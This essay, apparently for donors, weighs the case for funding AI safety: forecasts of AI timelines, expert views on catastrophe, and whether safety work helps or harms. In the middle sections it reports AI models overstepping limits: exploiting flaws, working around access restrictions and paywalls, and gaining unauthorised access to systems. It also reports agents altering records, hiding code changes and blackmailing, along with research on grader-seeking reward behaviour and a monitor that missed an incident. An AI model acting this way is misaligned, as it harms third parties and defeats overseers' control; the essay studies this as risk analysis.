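A fund's past grants can show a donor whether its staff choose well among AI safety projects, but not whether AI safety is worth funding. That depends on four claims: very capable AI is near, it could cause a catastrophe, extra money or work lowers the chance of one, and the work does not do harm on balance. Karnofsky used "robustness" to mean that a claim would hold up as people learned more. Nobody can observe this directly, but a donor can check how much estimates vary, whether they come from independent sources, and whether they have stayed steady as evidence arrived. The first two claims, about the danger, do much better on these checks than the last two, about what a donation achieves.

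### Whether very capable AI is near

Forecasters' AI timelines still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If so, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' date probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

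AI could become dangerous well before it beats professionals in every office job. Another survey question is closer to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, and superforecasters gave about 32%.

The two groups' close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they follow the same news and the same tests of AI systems. The experts would also remain uncertain even if they settled every dispute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

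The forecasts have been fairly steady. Experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that models AI progress, likewise reports only slightly shorter timelines.

But the forecasts that can already be checked have been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In 2025 the median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one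 of mathematics' most famous open questions. That is equivalent to about a 6% chance each year, but it happened in about one year. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes the change as people going from dealing with chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

AI progress has repeatedly come sooner than forecast, which suggests that the long-range forecasts are still too late. How far off they are depends partly on what happens when AI does most AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about this (METR 2025) because researchers disagreed so much about what its measurements implied, with some expecting an economic transformation and others doubting it. A donor can be confident that AI will matter enormously within a few decades, but not that it will do so within five years.

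### Whether it could cause a catastrophe

In 2012 Karnofsky took the silence of AI researchers as a sign that they had good counterarguments. But in 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the survey to argue against the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote themselves, since most respondents were academics with no company ties.

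The survey collects opinions about something that has never happened, and nearly half the researchers gave a figure below 10%. Many of them have also read the same books and papers, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is only 0.1, the 1,580 opinions carry no more information than ten independent ones. Even so, the survey makes it hard to believe that researchers in the field know of a decisive objection they haven't stated.

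People who build the systems are worried too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, important staff who were staying publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Benton (2026), whom Hubinger used to manage, points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money.

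Self-interest can also lead people to play down the danger. Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create deep learning, admits in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time because he loved the work and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm.

Sceptics mostly dispute the timing. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. Decker still accepts that an AI could one day evade monitoring long enough to cause a disaster. Decker's position is compatible with Hubinger's figure, so informed opinion varies less than the tone of the debate suggests.

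Some evidence now comes from models' behaviour as well as from opinion. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that a number of concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, when models began to show early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes what its model Claude did on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*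 (2026) reports that Claude told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had analysed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The company first thought Claude had simply believed the targets were simulated, but on closer study it concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief and that Claude was willing to risk harm to finish its task. Pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. But Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

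Incidents like these are likely whether or not AI stays controllable, because new technology usually behaves in unintended ways. If they are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 18%. Seeing a model scheme for its own ends would justify a much larger increase.

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied a possible source of such behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, decides which outputs earn a reward. The researchers tested whether this teaches models to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. This is hard to tell because a model that adopts a style of code after learning that the grader favours it may be seeking approval, or may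 have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader favours one thing and the users or developers want another, and observed which preference the models followed.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This supports one part of the worry Karnofsky described in 2016, that a program might come to pursue its reward signal instead of what people want. It doesn't show that such a model would try to seize control, or that safety training fails to correct the tendency.

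The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is fairly robust, because surveys, company staff and experiments all support it and the evidence has grown each year. Estimates of its probability are not robust, and a donor could reasonably choose 2% or 30%.

### Whether more work lowers the chance

Safety researchers can change how models behave in tests. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered. The training result is close to what a donor wants to know, because it comes from varying the amount of safety work and measuring the effect.

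However, this result comes from a test, and the models may have recognised that the recreated incident was a simulation. Fixing one problem also doesn't prevent others. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on an older test in which models resorted to blackmail, but its researchers have since described agents that alter records, hide code changes, mislabel transcripts or coach a human to act for them.

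Adding safeguards helps less when they share a weakness. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems reads a model's written reasoning to look for recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

Even if safety work is effective, a donation to it may achieve little. An AI company has its own reasons to stop its products from attacking strangers, so a donor who pays for such work may only save the company money. Donations matter more for work that no company would fund, such as research that criticises the companies.

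People disagree about how much more money would help. In a forum discussion on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one commenter estimated that $0.1 billion was spent on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, adding $0.1 billion to each would double safety spending and raise capabilities spending by 0.05%. The safety figure is out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three times as much in 2025. Another commenter saw very little hope in spending more on technical alignment, because it had progressed so slowly over 22 years and few researchers could explain how they would keep their insights from helping to build more capable AI. Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, also thinks alignment research is hard to speed up. He notes that climate activists managed to get money into renewable energy, but thinks alignment has much less clear measures of success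 and is less limited by money.

It is well established that safety work improves AI models' behaviour in tests. But estimates of how much another million dollars would lower the chance of a catastrophe are guesses, and reasonable ones differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Whether the work helps or harms

Safety work could increase the danger if, as the commenter worries, its insights help to build more capable AI. People who share the same view of the danger disagree about whether safety work adds to it, especially when the work takes place inside a leading AI company.

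In October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave those companies. He argued that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has a stake in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI and wants to hire the people who leave.

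The companies' leaders share much of Bengio's diagnosis. Anthropic says alignment and security must mature faster than AI's abilities, and it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing development. Bengio says Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his. He thinks they don't act on these views because each American company believes it has to develop the technology first and that only it will use the technology morally.

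The blogger Scott Alexander has made the fuller case for staying. He calls the opposing view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument that a global pause (Plan A) would be best but probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance, on this view, therefore lies in Plan C, in which companies that take alignment seriously lead the race and use their lead to make AI safe. Plan C gets worse if the most careful people quit. Decker makes a similar point in economic terms, arguing that monitoring and delay are costly and that only a company with a lead can afford them.

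The argument depends on the size of that lead. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If racing brings dangerous AI forward by a year and gives the leader one extra month for safety work, the world has eleven fewer months for that work. A defender could reply that a month of safety work is worth more than a month today if researchers have nearly dangerous models to study and to help them. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, which it could hardly have done from outside the race.

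*Contra Scott on SURA* objects that Plan C is effectively the same as an openly nationalist plan to win the race, since both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and so should accelerate. Such a rule gives every company that trusts itself a reason to go faster, and each one that does gives the others another reason.

Stopping alone might achieve more than Alexander suggests. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company pause its work on more capable models, move the staff who do that work to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Resignations may also have some effect. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's announcement, when several chief executives also called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz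 expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, but concedes that the direction of the effect is unclear.

Many of the people who judge these questions for donors have ties to AI companies. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that the field puts too much into befriending the companies and too little into holding them to account. He describes Coefficient Giving's AI governance spending as going almost entirely to the friendly approach and says that it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. One of its largest early grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and Karnofsky, its former chief executive, now works at Anthropic. If funders, researchers and company staff move between the same few organisations, their agreement that working with the companies helps is weaker evidence than it appears, though this doesn't make their judgement wrong.

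### A calculation with a doubtful sign

Suppose that $1 billion of extra work would change the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Let D be the chance of the catastrophe without the money, and let N be the 8 billion people alive today. The work removes a share e of the danger if it helps and adds the same share if it harms, and p is the probability that it helps. The expected number of lives saved is

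N × D × e × (2p − 1)

If D is 10%, e is 1% and p is 60%, the money saves 1.6 million lives in expectation. The same money would avert about 1.8 million deaths at VillageReach's 2010 cost of $545 per death averted. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Figure that changes | Range | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Danger (D) | 5% to 20% | 0.8 million to 3.2 million |
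| Size of the effect (e) | 0.1% to 10% | 0.16 million to 16 million |
| Chance that the work helps (p) | 40% to 80% | −1.6 million to 4.8 million |

Better evidence about the danger can't settle the matter. If p is 40%, raising the danger from 10% to 20% doubles the expected loss from 1.6 million to 3.2 million lives.

The surveys and incident reports of the past two years also do little to reduce the overall error, because they all bear on the level of danger rather than the size of the work's effect. Suppose the donor knows the work helps, and the error is 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two) for the danger and one order of magnitude for the size of the effect. The variances add up to 1.09, so the error of the product is about 1.04 orders of magnitude. Learning the exact level of danger would reduce that error only to 1.

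Whether the work helps or harms matters even more when future people are counted. With 10^16 of them, the work saves 20 billion lives in expectation if p is 50.1% and loses 20 billion if p is 49.9%. Nobody can estimate p to within a fifth of a percentage point, so a donor who relies on this calculation alone is basing the decision on a guess.

### How a cluster thinker uses the same facts

A cluster thinker would treat the calculation as one perspective and limit its weight, because e and p are so uncertain. Several of the other perspectives have changed since 2012. Expert opinion, which counted against the Singularity Institute then, now supports working on the problem. Companies have documented misbehaviour that was once hypothetical. Regression to normality no longer clearly favours ignoring AI, and it may count against the companies, since most people would agree with Mowshowitz that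 anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. A cluster thinker can therefore support AI risk work much more confidently than in 2012, and that support doesn't depend on multiplying by 10^16.

These perspectives agree more about the problem than the solution, so the choice of project matters a lot. Safety research inside a leading company has the best access and some measured results, but it may speed up the race. More of the perspectives favour independent evaluation, where the potential for harm is less obvious. Even a good evaluation can do harm, though, if it reassures the public about a model that is dangerous in ways nobody tested. METR, which Benton left Anthropic to join, has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to the company's transcripts and staff.

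Cluster thinking is also a reason to be cautious about arguments in which one consideration outweighs all the rest. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do almost no harm compared with regulating it too little, because overregulation would usually just cause an unintended delay. The argument depends on her further claim that society is unlikely to stop AI for an extremely long time. If overregulation had a real chance of ending AI development for good, a sequence thinker could multiply that chance by everything humanity might lose, and the same method would support the opposite policy. A cluster thinker would want to know how well supported each claim is before letting either determine the policy.

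After an effective altruism conference, one attendee recently described their main disagreement with others there as one between cluster thinking and sequence thinking. The others kept asking whether a particular policy or technical win mattered if a harder one didn't follow. The attendee thought the harder one might well fail and the easier one could still matter a great deal.

Suppose the partial win is a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents, and the harder one is a global agreement to limit AI, which has a 5% chance. If the law is worth 100 units with an agreement and nothing without one, its expected value is 5. If the reports would still have a 20% chance of helping to prevent a disaster without an agreement, and preventing it is worth 50 units, that adds 9.5. The law may also make the agreement more likely. Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain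 AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. If reporting raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 7%, and the agreement itself is worth 1,000 units, the law's total expected value is about 36.

Another participant objected that a sequence thinker can do all of this by adding the missing routes to a single model. The reply was that people who rely on one model tend to leave such routes out and then conclude that a step is useless. The objector suspected that this claim rested on little more than impressions.

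The objector is right about the definition, since a better diagram of causes is still one model. But the reply describes the problem Karnofsky had warned about, a step missing from the model, although here the omission makes a modest plan look pointless rather than making an unusual one look too good. A cluster thinker in his sense would also look for evidence outside the diagram, such as whether accident-reporting rules made flying safer before anyone had agreed on how to prevent crashes.
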